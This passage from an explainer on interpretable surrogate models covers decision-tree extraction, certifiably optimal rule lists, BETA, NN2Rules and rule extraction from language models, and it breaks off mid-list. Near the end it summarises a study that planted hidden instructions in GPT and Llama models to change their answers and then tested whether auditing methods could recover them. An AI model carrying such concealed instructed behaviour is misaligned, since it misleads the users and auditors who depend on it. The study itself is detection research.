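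*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected 1,000 near-optimal logistic models, each limited to 10 of 1,000 strongly correlated features. In the resulting importance analysis, feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, with a similar score, because the two were almost interchangeable. An analysis of only the best model would have included one of them without showing that the other would work as well.

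## How can a decision tree stand in for a more complex model?

A surrogate decision tree can show what an importance score leaves out, such as how much income the bank's model requires and whether that amount depends on debt.

### How a tree grows

A tree starts as a single leaf, which gives every input the same output. The algorithm turns this leaf into an internal node with a test, such as "income above 40,000", and adds two new leaves, one for each answer. It then does the same to the new leaves. Each leaf outputs the most common label among the examples that reach it.

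To choose a test, the algorithm compares how mixed the labels are before and after the split. A common measure is the Gini impurity of a node:

1 − Σ p_y²

Here p_y is the share of the node's examples with label y. The impurity is 0 when all the labels are the same, and it is at most 0.5 when there are two labels. The algorithm picks the feature and threshold that reduce the impurity most, weighting each new leaf by the share of examples it receives.

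The model in the earlier example approves only the quarter of applicants who have both a high income and low debt, so the impurity at the root is 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375. A split on income creates a low-income leaf with an impurity of 0, because the model refuses everyone there, and a high-income leaf with an impurity of 0.5. Each leaf receives half the applicants, so the weighted impurity falls to 0.25, a gain of 0.125. A split on age gains nothing. Splitting the high-income leaf on debt removes the remaining impurity, and the resulting three-leaf tree reproduces the model exactly.

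This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step and never revises it. The standard algorithms CART and C4.5 work this way, although C4.5 uses a measure based on entropy.

A tree that learns from recorded outcomes soon runs short of data. Five levels of splits divide 400 loans into leaves of about 12 each, so the lowest splits are based on few loans. When the labels come from the model f, the analyst can invent more applicants who would reach a given leaf and run f on them. These labels also have no noise, because f always gives the same output for the same input, whereas two borrowers with identical records may differ in whether they repay.

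In an ordinary tree, the share of the most common label in a leaf estimates how likely the predicted outcome is. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) point out in *REASONX* that in a surrogate, this share estimates the fidelity at that leaf. A reader can therefore see which branches describe f well.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN around this ability to get more labels. The trained network is the oracle that labels the training examples and any further inputs the algorithm generates. TREPAN considers a minimum number of examples before each split, which was 1,000 in the experiments. If only 30 training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates 970 more that satisfy all the tests on the path to that node.

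The method generates inputs by drawing each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. This ignores correlations between features, so the inputs can include impossible combinations, as they can with shuffling. Some of the tree's splits may then describe how the network extrapolates to those combinations.

Most tree algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the node where there is most fidelity to gain:

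priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node n. A node with a reach of 0.4 and a fidelity of 0.9 has a priority of 0.04. One with a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.5 has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. If the analyst stops the algorithm early, the tree already covers the most important distinctions.

TREPAN's trees can also use m-of-n tests, which hold when at least m of n conditions do, such as at least two of "high income", "low debt" and "ten years in the same job". An ordinary tree would need several nodes to express this. To build such a test, TREPAN finds the best single-feature split and then adds conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. A node stays a leaf if the queries show with high confidence that nearly all inputs there receive the same label. The experiments also limited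 each tree to 15 internal nodes.

Besides the heart-disease and promoter tasks, Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on votes in the US Congress and on recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins. Fidelity was 95.9 percent on the votes and 92.4 percent on the protein-coding task. In all four tasks, the extracted trees predicted the true labels better than C4.5 trees trained directly on those labels, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. On heart disease, the C4.5 tree's accuracy was 71.0 percent, about 11 percentage points lower than the extracted tree's.

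For the protein-coding task, C4.5's tree had 155 internal nodes, while TREPAN's had only 10, containing 36 conditions in total. Craven and Shavlik used such counts as a proxy for readability and did not test the trees on readers.

Their networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who survey combinations of trees and neural networks, consider ordinary trees too limited to approximate modern deep networks. They add that m-of-n tests are awkward with many features, and that several successors to TREPAN returned to ordinary splits.

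### Sampling inside each leaf

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate the extra inputs from a distribution that can reflect some of the correlations between features. They fit a mixture of K Gaussian distributions to the training inputs:

p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ Πᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ²)

Component j has a weight φⱼ and, for each feature i, a mean μⱼᵢ and a variance σⱼᵢ². The features are independent within a component but not in the mixture as a whole. One component might represent young applicants with low incomes, and another might represent older applicants with higher incomes.

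The form of the mixture also makes it easy to sample inside a leaf. The tests on the path to a leaf confine each feature i to an interval from sᵢ to tᵢ, which may be unbounded on either side. With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the steps are:

1. Multiply the weight of each component by the probability that it produces an input in the leaf, Πᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)], and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
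2. Draw a component according to the new weights.
3. Draw each feature from that component's Gaussian, cut off at sᵢ and tᵢ.
4. Run f on the result to obtain its label.

Every sample lands in the leaf. The older "born-again trees" method, which Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996, instead draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that fall outside the leaf. If a leaf covers one input in 1,000, the older method needs about 1,000 draws for each example it keeps.

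To choose splits, Bastani and colleagues weight the Gini impurity of a region C by its probability:

H(f, C) = (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C]

If C_N stands for the tests on the path to leaf N, the gain from splitting that leaf on feature i at threshold t is

G(i, t) = H(f, C_N) − H(f, C_N and xᵢ ≤ t) − H(f, C_N and xᵢ > t)

The algorithm estimates these probabilities from n samples (1,000 in one experiment and 200 in another) and always splits the leaf with the highest gain. In the loan example, G for income at the root is the 0.125 calculated above.

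With unlimited samples, the estimates would be exact and the algorithm would produce what Bastani and colleagues call the exact greedy tree, T*. They prove that the extracted tree converges to T*, meaning that for any ε and δ above zero, some number of samples n is enough for the two trees to agree on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires a continuous, bounded density on a bounded region, and no ties between the best splits. The loan example breaks the last condition because income and debt have the same gain at the root, so either could come first.

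The theorem does not specify how large n must be, and with a finite n two extractions from the same model can still produce different trees. It also does not guarantee fidelity to f, because a T* with few leaves may approximate a complicated model poorly no matter how many samples are used.

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART on 12 further models. For classification they measured fidelity by the F1 score, which combines the share of a tree's positive outputs that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. Here "correct" means in agreement with f, and 1 is a perfect score. For numerical outputs they used the mean squared difference from f, where lower is better. Their trees came closer to f in all 12 cases, including these:

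| Model copied | Measure | Tree with sampling | CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer, neural network | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Dermatology, neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Student grades, random forest | Squared difference | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades, neural network | Squared difference | 4.27 | 5.10 |
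| Pendulum controller | Squared difference | 0.56 | 1.66 |

The prostate-cancer data contain only 97 records, so extra examples could add the most there. With 569 breast-cancer records, the improvement was about 0.01. Sampling also doesn't help when the tree is too simple for the model. On the student grades, which run from 0 to 20, the tree's predictions typically differed from the forest's by about 0.6 points but from the neural network's by about 2, so the tree is a poor guide to the network's prediction for an individual student.

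### What the trees revealed

The most detailed case is a random forest that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes from 384 features, including diagnoses, prescriptions and age. Bastani and colleagues trained it on the records of a healthcare provider with 578 patients. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree extracted from the forest predicted low risk if they had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and high risk otherwise.

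A physician said that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, but that patients with such a diagnosis had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have recommended ways to reduce their risk. The records supported this explanation, since among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit had a significantly higher risk than those with one. Using the forest's prediction to guide treatment could therefore mislead a hospital into stopping preventive care for patients whose risk is low only because they receive it.

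Importance scores would not have revealed this pattern. None of the diagnoses in the branch was among the forest's top 40 features by relative influence, an importance score for tree ensembles. The correlation between abdominal pain and high risk was only 0.008 among all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

In a companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) introduced a deliberate error to test whether the extracted trees would expose it. They trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, but included the time until it returned as a feature. This feature appeared in all ten extracted trees and at the root of six.

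They also extracted a tree from each of ten forests that predicted student grades, with gender among the features. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, and for those seven, changing the recorded gender shifted the forest's prediction by 0.49 points on average. For the other three, the average shift was still 0.25 points. A feature's absence from a small tree doesn't show that the model ignores it, so an auditor who wants to rule out the use of gender needs to test the model directly.

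### Whether people can use the trees

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could read the trees correctly. They recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, and compared trees with rule lists and with decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. For the diabetes forest, each student answered five questions about a tree with 31 nodes and five about a rule list. One question was whether the tree or list classed otherwise healthy patients above a certain age as high risk. Another was which patients a hospital should target with a stop-smoking programme to reduce diabetes risk.

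The students answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), although the tree was much larger. On a question about patients who take arthritis medication, students using the rule list had to notice that only the first three lines applied to these patients, and 65 percent answered correctly. With the tree, 91 percent answered the corresponding question correctly.

The other three questions compared a 15-node tree with a decision set for a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. One was whether the controller's action depended on the cart's position, which in theory it should not. The students again did slightly better with the tree, but the difference was not statistically significant.

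A student can read a surrogate correctly and still be wrong about the model f. Bastani and colleagues therefore checked the surrogates' answers against the original models. On four of the diabetes questions, the tree's answers matched the forest's on all four and the rule list's matched on three. All the answers about the controller matched.

The results may not carry over to doctors or loan officers, since all the participants knew machine learning. The study also used one tree for each task, and the wording of the questions had to differ between formats.

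### Guarantees from a limited number of queries

In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) calculate how many queries are enough to guarantee a given fidelity. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the tree should disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.

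The reasoning is simplest for a tree that matches f on the whole sample. A tree that disagrees with f on more than a share ε of inputs matches it on m random inputs with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the class contains |H| trees, the probability that any such bad tree passes is below |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. This is less than δ if

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

Ozaki and colleagues set |H| to n²² for trees with n internal nodes and 22 features. For n = 3, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this formula gives 119 examples. Their own formula, which also allows for trees that make up to k errors on the sample, gives 124 for the same case with k = 0. However, it contains an extra factor of ε inside the logarithm and gives too few examples when ε is very small.

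The TREPAC algorithm uses the complex model f to label a sample of the required size, then grows a decision tree until it makes at most k errors or reaches the size limit. If the tree reaches that limit and still makes more than k errors, the guarantee does not apply.

TREPAC was tested on four language models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. Each sentence gave a person's period of birth, location and occupation, and the model had to choose between "he" and "she". Occupation mattered most in the extracted trees. The most frequent rule, that a nurse is female, made up half of the common rules. Rules that industrialists, footballers and boxers are male came next. Every tree had a training error below 0.2, but a tree needed 18 internal nodes to match the language models on the whole sample.

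The test shows that the calculation is practical, but the guarantee was hardly needed. The template allows only 360 different sentences, and the samples contained between 124 and 546, so fidelity could have been measured exactly by querying every sentence. An ε of 0.2 also permits disagreement on one sentence in five.

For larger input spaces, a simpler check for any surrogate is to measure how often it agrees with f on new random inputs. If a finished tree agrees with f on 92 percent of 1,000 such inputs, its fidelity on the distribution they came from is between about 90 and 94 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Like the PAC guarantee, this check applies only to the distribution that supplied the inputs.

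### Turning a forest into one tree

A random forest consists of trees, so it can be converted into a single tree that gives the same output for every input. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) construct the smallest such tree. They collect all the thresholds in the forest, which divide the input space into boxes. The forest's vote is constant within each box, so the new tree needs no other thresholds.

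Their algorithm finds the minimum depth D for a region R from the depths of smaller regions:

- If the forest gives the same output throughout R, then D(R) = 0.
- Otherwise, D(R) is the smallest value of 1 + max(D(R_left), D(R_right)) over all possible splits of R.

The algorithm stores each result for reuse and skips splits that cannot improve on the best one so far. Even so, the number of boxes grows quickly. Ten features with nine thresholds each produce 10¹⁰ boxes. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is also NP-hard. By contrast, a computer can quickly check whether two single trees are equivalent by comparing their leaves.

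They tested the method on six data sets, using forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves per tree. On average, a forest had 51 leaves in total, while the exact tree of minimum depth had 567. Minimising the number of leaves instead of the depth reduced the average to 227. The smallest exact tree had 39 leaves on a credit-risk data set from the company FICO, but 890 on a breast cancer data set.

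Many of these leaves describe inputs that never occur, because the forest's trees combine in complicated ways even where there are no data. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every split that had no training examples on one side. This reduced the average number of leaves to 33, while accuracy on new data fell only from 0.804 to 0.803. However, the pruned tree no longer matches the forest everywhere, so the two may give different answers on individual cases even though their accuracy is nearly equal.

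Computing time grew exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still matches the original model exactly but does not guarantee the smallest tree. Its trees had about 20 percent more leaves than necessary, and it handled a data set with 50 features in under a minute.

In their July 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise in which the simpler model must match the original exactly, but only in plausible regions of the input space. Researchers already used this approach in 2026 to remove redundant trees from a forest. For neural networks, Vidal and Ferry consider an exact match usually unachievable.

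### Trees that are not greedy

A greedy algorithm can miss a short, accurate tree. Suppose the bank's model approves applicants whose income and debt are both high or both low, and refuses the others. A split on income leaves half the applicants approved on each side, and so does a split on debt. Neither split reduces the impurity, so with exact probabilities the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues stops at the root with a fidelity of 0.5. Yet a four-leaf tree that splits on income and then on debt matches the model perfectly.

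An optimal tree algorithm searches over whole trees instead. For a surrogate g, it could minimise

(1/m) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)] + λ × (number of leaves)

over m queried inputs. The first term is the share of disagreements, and λ sets how much fidelity an extra leaf must add to be worth including. Vidal and Ferry point out that existing solvers for optimal trees could be used for surrogates simply by replacing the true labels with the model's outputs. When trees learn from true labels, several studies have found that optimal ones are a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones.

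Searching for an optimal tree is slow in the worst case, and much recent research is about speeding it up. SPLIT, a method from 2025, optimises the upper levels of the tree exactly and uses greedy splits near the leaves. It is much faster than a full search, and its trees are close to optimal. Other algorithms from the same year organise the search to use less memory and time, or specialise in numerical features with many possible thresholds.

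The computation needed by one major family of solvers depends mainly on the number of features and thresholds rather than the number of examples. This suits surrogates, because querying f for more examples usually takes little computation. The resulting tree is still optimal only for the sampled inputs and the chosen λ.

There may also be many trees that are almost as good. PRAXIS, a 2026 algorithm that Vidal and Ferry describe, finds most of the near-optimal trees for a data set orders of magnitude faster than exact enumeration. If the trees are fitted to labels from f, an analyst could use them to see which splits appear in nearly every faithful tree and which have close substitutes.

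## How do rule lists and rule sets describe a model?

Each path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf is an if-then rule. Rule lists and rule sets consist of such rules without a tree, so the rules don't all have to start with the same question.

### Reading a rule in its place

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, give a list of three rules and a default for the chance that a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic:

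1. If the passenger is male and adult, 21 percent.
2. Otherwise, if the passenger travelled in third class, 44 percent.
3. Otherwise, if the passenger travelled in first class, 96 percent.
4. Otherwise, 88 percent.

The first rule that applies decides. A reader who looks only at the third rule might conclude that 96 percent of first-class passengers survived, but the first rule has already removed the adult men. The figure is for women and children in first class. In general, if a₁, a₂ and so on are the if-parts of the rules, rule k covers the inputs for which

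aₖ and not a₁ and not a₂ … and not aₖ₋₁

The seventh rule in a list therefore applies only to cases that none of the first six rules match. A rule's percentage also depends on its position. If the first-class rule came first, it would also cover men, and its percentage would be lower.

In an unordered rule set, each rule applies independently of the others. The second Titanic rule would have to be split into two, one for women in third class and one for children in third class. Two rules in a set can apply to the same input and give different outputs, so the set needs a way to choose between them. It also needs a default output for inputs that no rule covers.

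Any rule list can be rewritten as a tree and vice versa, but the sizes may differ. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites Ronald Rivest's 1987 result that rule lists with at most k conditions per rule can express everything that trees of depth k can, and more. For example, a list of ten rules with one condition each may need a tree ten levels deep. Short rules are not always easier to use, however. In the study by Bastani and colleagues, students answered more accurately with a tree than with a rule list.

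### Bayesian rule lists

Letham and colleagues wanted to replace black-box models with readable ones, so they trained their lists on true labels. Their method, Bayesian rule lists, estimates which lists are most probable given the data.

It first uses a standard data-mining algorithm to collect candidate if-parts, which are all the combinations of conditions that are short enough and common enough. In the main experiment, a combination could have at most two conditions and had to hold for at least 10 percent of patients, which left about 2,200 candidates.

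The method then assigns each possible list a prior probability, before looking at the labels. The number of rules m follows a Poisson distribution, cut off at the number of candidates:

p(m) ∝ λᵐ / m!

The analyst sets λ to the expected list length, which was 3 in this experiment. The number of conditions in each rule follows a second Poisson distribution, with an expected value of 1. Candidates with the same number of conditions are equally likely. There are also far more long lists than short ones, so any particular long list has a very small prior probability.

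The labels then favour lists whose rules separate the outcomes well. With two possible labels and a uniform prior on each rule's percentage, the probability of the labels given a list is

Π Nⱼ₀! Nⱼ₁! / (Nⱼ₀ + Nⱼ₁ + 1)!

where Nⱼ₀ and Nⱼ₁ are the numbers of examples with each label that rule j decides, and the product includes the default. A rule that decides ten examples with the same label contributes 1/11. If the labels are split five to five, it contributes only 1/2,772. An extra rule therefore has to separate the labels enough to make up for its cost in the prior.

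There are too many lists to score them all, so the method takes a random walk among them, using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Each step proposes to move, add or remove a rule. The algorithm accepts the proposal with a probability that depends on how probable the new list is compared with the current one. In the long run, the walk visits each list in proportion to its probability. Letham and colleagues ran three walks from different starting points, discarded the first half of each, and checked that the walks agreed. They then chose the most probable list visited among those of roughly average length and rule width.

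In simulations where a five-rule list generated the labels, the walk settled closer to that list as the number of examples grew from 100 to 5,000. The method also found the eight ways to win at tic-tac-toe and classified every final board correctly. The greedy tree algorithm CART classified only 90 percent correctly, although a tree can represent the solution perfectly.

The medical test used the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Fourteen percent of the patients had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. Doctors often estimate this risk with the CHADS₂ score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. Letham and colleagues gave their method 4,146 drugs and medical conditions to choose from, as well as age and gender.

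One of the resulting lists had six rules and a default. The first rule gave patients over 60 who were paralysed on one side a stroke risk of 58.9 percent, and the second gave patients with a cerebrovascular disorder a risk of 47.8 percent. The last rule gave patients aged 70 or under a risk of 4.6 percent, but only if they matched none of the five rules above it, so this figure does not apply to a 65-year-old with a previous stroke.

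Letham and colleagues compared the methods by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient who had a stroke receives a higher risk than a random patient who did not. The lists averaged 0.756 on held-out patients, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂, 0.704 for CART and 0.774 for a random forest. The lists had the advantage of being trained on patients from the same database, whereas CHADS₂ was fixed in advance. CART had the same advantage but still did worse than CHADS₂. Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists raised the AUC to 0.775, but a reader cannot follow how the combined lists produce a prediction.

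### CORELS and the certificate of optimality

A random walk may miss the best list, and it can't show how far the chosen list falls short. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, address this with CORELS, which searches for the list d that minimises

R(d) = (share of training examples that d gets wrong) + λK

Here K is the number of rules, not counting the default, and λ is now a penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1 percent of the examples to be worth adding.

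Trying every list is impractical because 122 candidate if-parts can form about 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion of five. CORELS builds lists from the top down and uses branch and bound to discard most of them without evaluating them. The first rule that applies determines the prediction, so rules added at the bottom of a list can't correct the mistakes of the rules above. The mistakes made by the first K rules, plus λK, are therefore a lower bound on R for every list that begins with those rules.

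Suppose the best list so far has R = 0.20, and λ is 0.01. If two opening rules already misclassify 18.5 percent of the examples, their bound is 0.185 + 0.02 = 0.205, so CORELS discards every list that starts with them. If they misclassify 17.5 percent, the bound is 0.195, so the two-rule list could still be the best. But a third rule would raise the bound to at least 0.205, so CORELS doesn't need to check any longer list that starts with these two rules.

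Other results reduce the search further. In an optimal list, every rule must correctly decide at least a share λ of the examples. The same if-parts together cover the same examples in any order, so CORELS keeps only the best order it has found. Without this last step, Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a realistic size.

When no candidates remain, CORELS has evaluated or ruled out every possible list made from these if-parts. This gives a certificate of optimality, which guarantees that no such list has a lower R on the training data than the best one found. In the experiments, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and took up to about ten minutes to prove that it was the best. The certificate does not cover lists that use other if-parts, or accuracy on new data.

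Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, the same county that supplied the COMPAS scores studied by Fisher and colleagues. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. With λ = 0.005, a typical optimal list was:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
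3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Such lists were right in 66.5 percent of cases on average over ten rounds of testing on held-out data, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS when a medium or high score counted as a yes. A model that always predicted no would have been right in about 54 percent. The lists and COMPAS also had similar error rates within each racial group, and both produced more false positives among black defendants than among white ones.

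The result shows that three rules can predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which is an argument for using the rules instead. It doesn't show that the list describes COMPAS, because two models with these accuracies could disagree on as many as 67.5 percent of people if they never made a mistake on the same person.

### Training the lists on a model's outputs

As with optimal trees, either method produces a surrogate if the analyst trains it on the outputs of the model f instead of the true labels. The CORELS certificate then guarantees that no other list built from the same candidates balances fidelity and length better on the queried inputs. The percentages in a Bayesian rule list show how closely each rule matches f, like the label shares in the leaves of a surrogate tree.

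The penalty can keep rare patterns out of such a surrogate. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from one small town, and 0.3 percent of applicants live there. With λ = 0.005, every rule in an optimal list has to decide at least 0.5 percent of the inputs correctly, so the list can't contain a rule just for that town. Its fidelity could still be 99.7 percent, even though it would omit behaviour that an auditor might be looking for. An auditor who suspects a rare pattern can lower λ or query more applicants from that group.

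### BETA

Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, designed a method specifically to explain an existing model. It is called BETA, for Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations, and needs only black-box access. To avoid the dependence on earlier rules, it uses rule sets with two levels. The outer conditions divide the inputs into regions, and the inner rules describe what the model does in each region. For the bank's model, the result could be:

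- For applicants with a low income: refuse.
- For applicants with a high income: if debt is high, refuse; if debt is low, approve.

BETA chooses the rules by maximising a weighted sum of five terms. The first term encourages fidelity by penalising each case where a rule applies to an example but gives a different output from f. The second penalises overlap between rules, and the third rewards covering more examples. The last two keep the description simple by penalising the total number of conditions and the use of the same feature in both an outer condition and its inner rules. The analyst also limits the number of rules, their width and the number of regions.

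Finding the best set is NP-hard, so BETA repeatedly deletes or exchanges rules as long as this improves the total. Lakkaraju and Caruana prove that the resulting set scores at least about a fifth of the highest possible total. This bound guarantees little fidelity, because the penalties are subtracted from large constants. A set with no rules has no disagreements, overlaps or conditions, so it already scores the maximum on four of the five terms.

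Lakkaraju and Caruana trained a five-layer neural network to diagnose depression from the records of about 33,000 people. They compared BETA with one-level rule sets and Bayesian rule lists, both trained on the network's outputs. To agree with the network on about 85 percent of cases, BETA needed an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. BETA's rules covered 95 to 98 percent of cases and overlapped in 1 to 2 percent.

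In an online study, 33 participants answered five questions about how the network would classify certain patients, such as whether it would always label a 65-year-old woman healthy.

| Surrogate | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| One-level rule set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

The order fits the argument that rules deep in a list are hard to read. Another 11 participants saw versions of BETA whose outer conditions used the features in the question, such as smoking and exercise. They answered 98.3 percent of questions correctly, in about half the time. But even when read correctly, BETA's rules would mispredict the network's output for roughly one patient in seven.

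### Rules from a network's weights

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) avoids this gap by working out the rules from the network's weights, which requires access to its internals. It applies to networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

They illustrate it with a small network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. Its inputs are 1 or 0 for each possible colour and size, and it has two hidden neurons:

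n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network's output is "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least 0. For a big red tomato, n₁ = 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n₂ = 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the total is 1 and the tomato is ripe. A medium red tomato gives the same result. For a small red tomato and every yellow one, both neurons are 0, so the total is −1. The network therefore reduces to two rules, "red and big" and "red and medium", with "not ripe" as the default.

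Larger networks have too many input combinations to try one by one. NN2Rules uses the fact that a ReLU neuron is a linear function of its inputs wherever it is active and 0 everywhere else. For each neuron in the first layer, the algorithm finds the combinations of feature values that make it active. In the next layer, it combines the rules of the incoming neurons, adds up their linear functions, and again finds the feature values that make the result positive. It repeats this for each layer up to the output.

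The full list matches the network on every input. To shorten it, Lal and Mithal dropped the rules that applied to no training example. They tested both versions of the list on networks with hidden layers of six and three neurons. For comparison, they trained a tree on the network's outputs, using a simplified form of TREPAN that made no extra queries.

| Data set | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity of tree | Short list, network's errors only | Tree, network's errors only |
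|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.855 |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.933 | 0.904 |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.531 | 0.875 |
| Car evaluation | 182 | 163 | 0.945 | 0.951 | 0.538 | 0.385 |

The last two columns count only the test cases that the network got wrong, which matter most to someone looking for faults. On two of the data sets, the short list matched the network on barely half of these cases, although its overall fidelity was about 0.95 or more. The full list matches the errors too, but its 12,802 rules are too many for a person to understand. The hidden layers in these networks also have only nine neurons, which is very few by modern standards.

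### Bins and the number of rules

All these methods work with categories, so someone has to divide numerical features into bins. The stroke study split age at 50, 60, 70 and 80, and CORELS put everyone from 26 to 45 into one group. If the bank's model treats applicants aged 27 and 44 differently, a list with this group can't reproduce the difference, even if the list is certified optimal. NN2Rules is exact only because the network was trained on binned inputs, with three bins for each numerical feature in the income data.

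Finer bins improve fidelity but require more rules. Suppose a model approves an applicant whenever income exceeds debt, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ten bins for each feature, nine rules of the form "income above 0.3 and debt at most 0.3" approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. They misclassify half the applicants whose income and debt fall in the same bin, or 5 percent of all applicants. With 20 bins per feature and 19 rules, the error falls to 2.5 percent.

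A smaller set of rules can be more faithful than a larger one, though. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two ways of extracting rules from a type of neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph. On the Cora data set, the new method had a fidelity of 90.7 percent with 77 rules, and the older one 78.6 percent with 318. On PubMed, the new method reached 99.9 percent with 31 rules, compared with 69.7 percent with 153.

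### Images, text and language models

Rules suit features that mean something on their own, such as income. A single pixel has little meaning by itself, and moving a photograph slightly to one side changes the value of nearly every pixel without changing what the photograph shows. Single words are more informative, but their meaning depends on the words around them. Despite this, researchers have recently tried three ways of extracting rules from language models.

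Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for rules inside the model. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and concentrated on its attention heads, the parts that let the model use earlier words when it processes the current one. They first broke down each head's output into learned features, using a second network trained for this purpose. They then used the model's weights to find pairs of inputs that activate each learned feature. The resulting rules take three forms:

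- A skip-gram rule requires one word or group of words to appear somewhere before another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses the result when a certain word is present, as "Montreal" would in the same sentence.
- A counting rule depends on how often a word appears.

Friedman and colleagues tested the skip-gram rules on 100 learned features per head by using them to predict whether each feature would be active in a given text. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all.

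Absence rules applied to more than a quarter of the learned features, even in the first layer. One learned feature seemed to respond to the ends of web addresses, but "twitter" earlier in the text suppressed it. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would be unlikely to notice the suppression. But the number of rules is a serious obstacle. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so 100 rules for each of the sampled learned features would make 1.44 million, and these still wouldn't describe the rest of the model.

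The second approach treats the language model as a black box and turns text into numbers. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) tests whether rule extraction can find known behaviours planted in five models from the GPT and Llama families. Each model explained thousands of topics related to health, climate and gender equality, and rated every topic on 11 scales, such as how common or how positive it is. Hidden instructions then changed the explanations of certain topics. For example, one instruction made the model write several paragraphs about topics that were uncommon but at least moderately positive. The extraction methods had to recover these conditions from the ratings and measurements of the answers, such as their length and readability.

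Across the 14 combinations of a condition and a measurement to be found, a single decision tree never ranked the exact condition first. RuleFit, which collects rules from many trees and keeps the most predictive ones, did so in 31 percent of cases on average. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, uses Shapley values to steer RuleFit towards important features, and reached 57 percent. When Sovrano measured whether the top rule picked out the right topics, even if its wording differed, the two methods scored almost the same, with median correlations of 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit.

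RuleSHAP still returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has a lot to read. The test also favoured the extraction methods, because the planted conditions used the same 11 ratings as the rules. If a model's behaviour depended on something those ratings don't measure, no rule could express it.

The third approach uses concepts in place of ratings. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, applied it to Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two language models that judge whether a text is harmful. Their method, GloVE, works in four steps:

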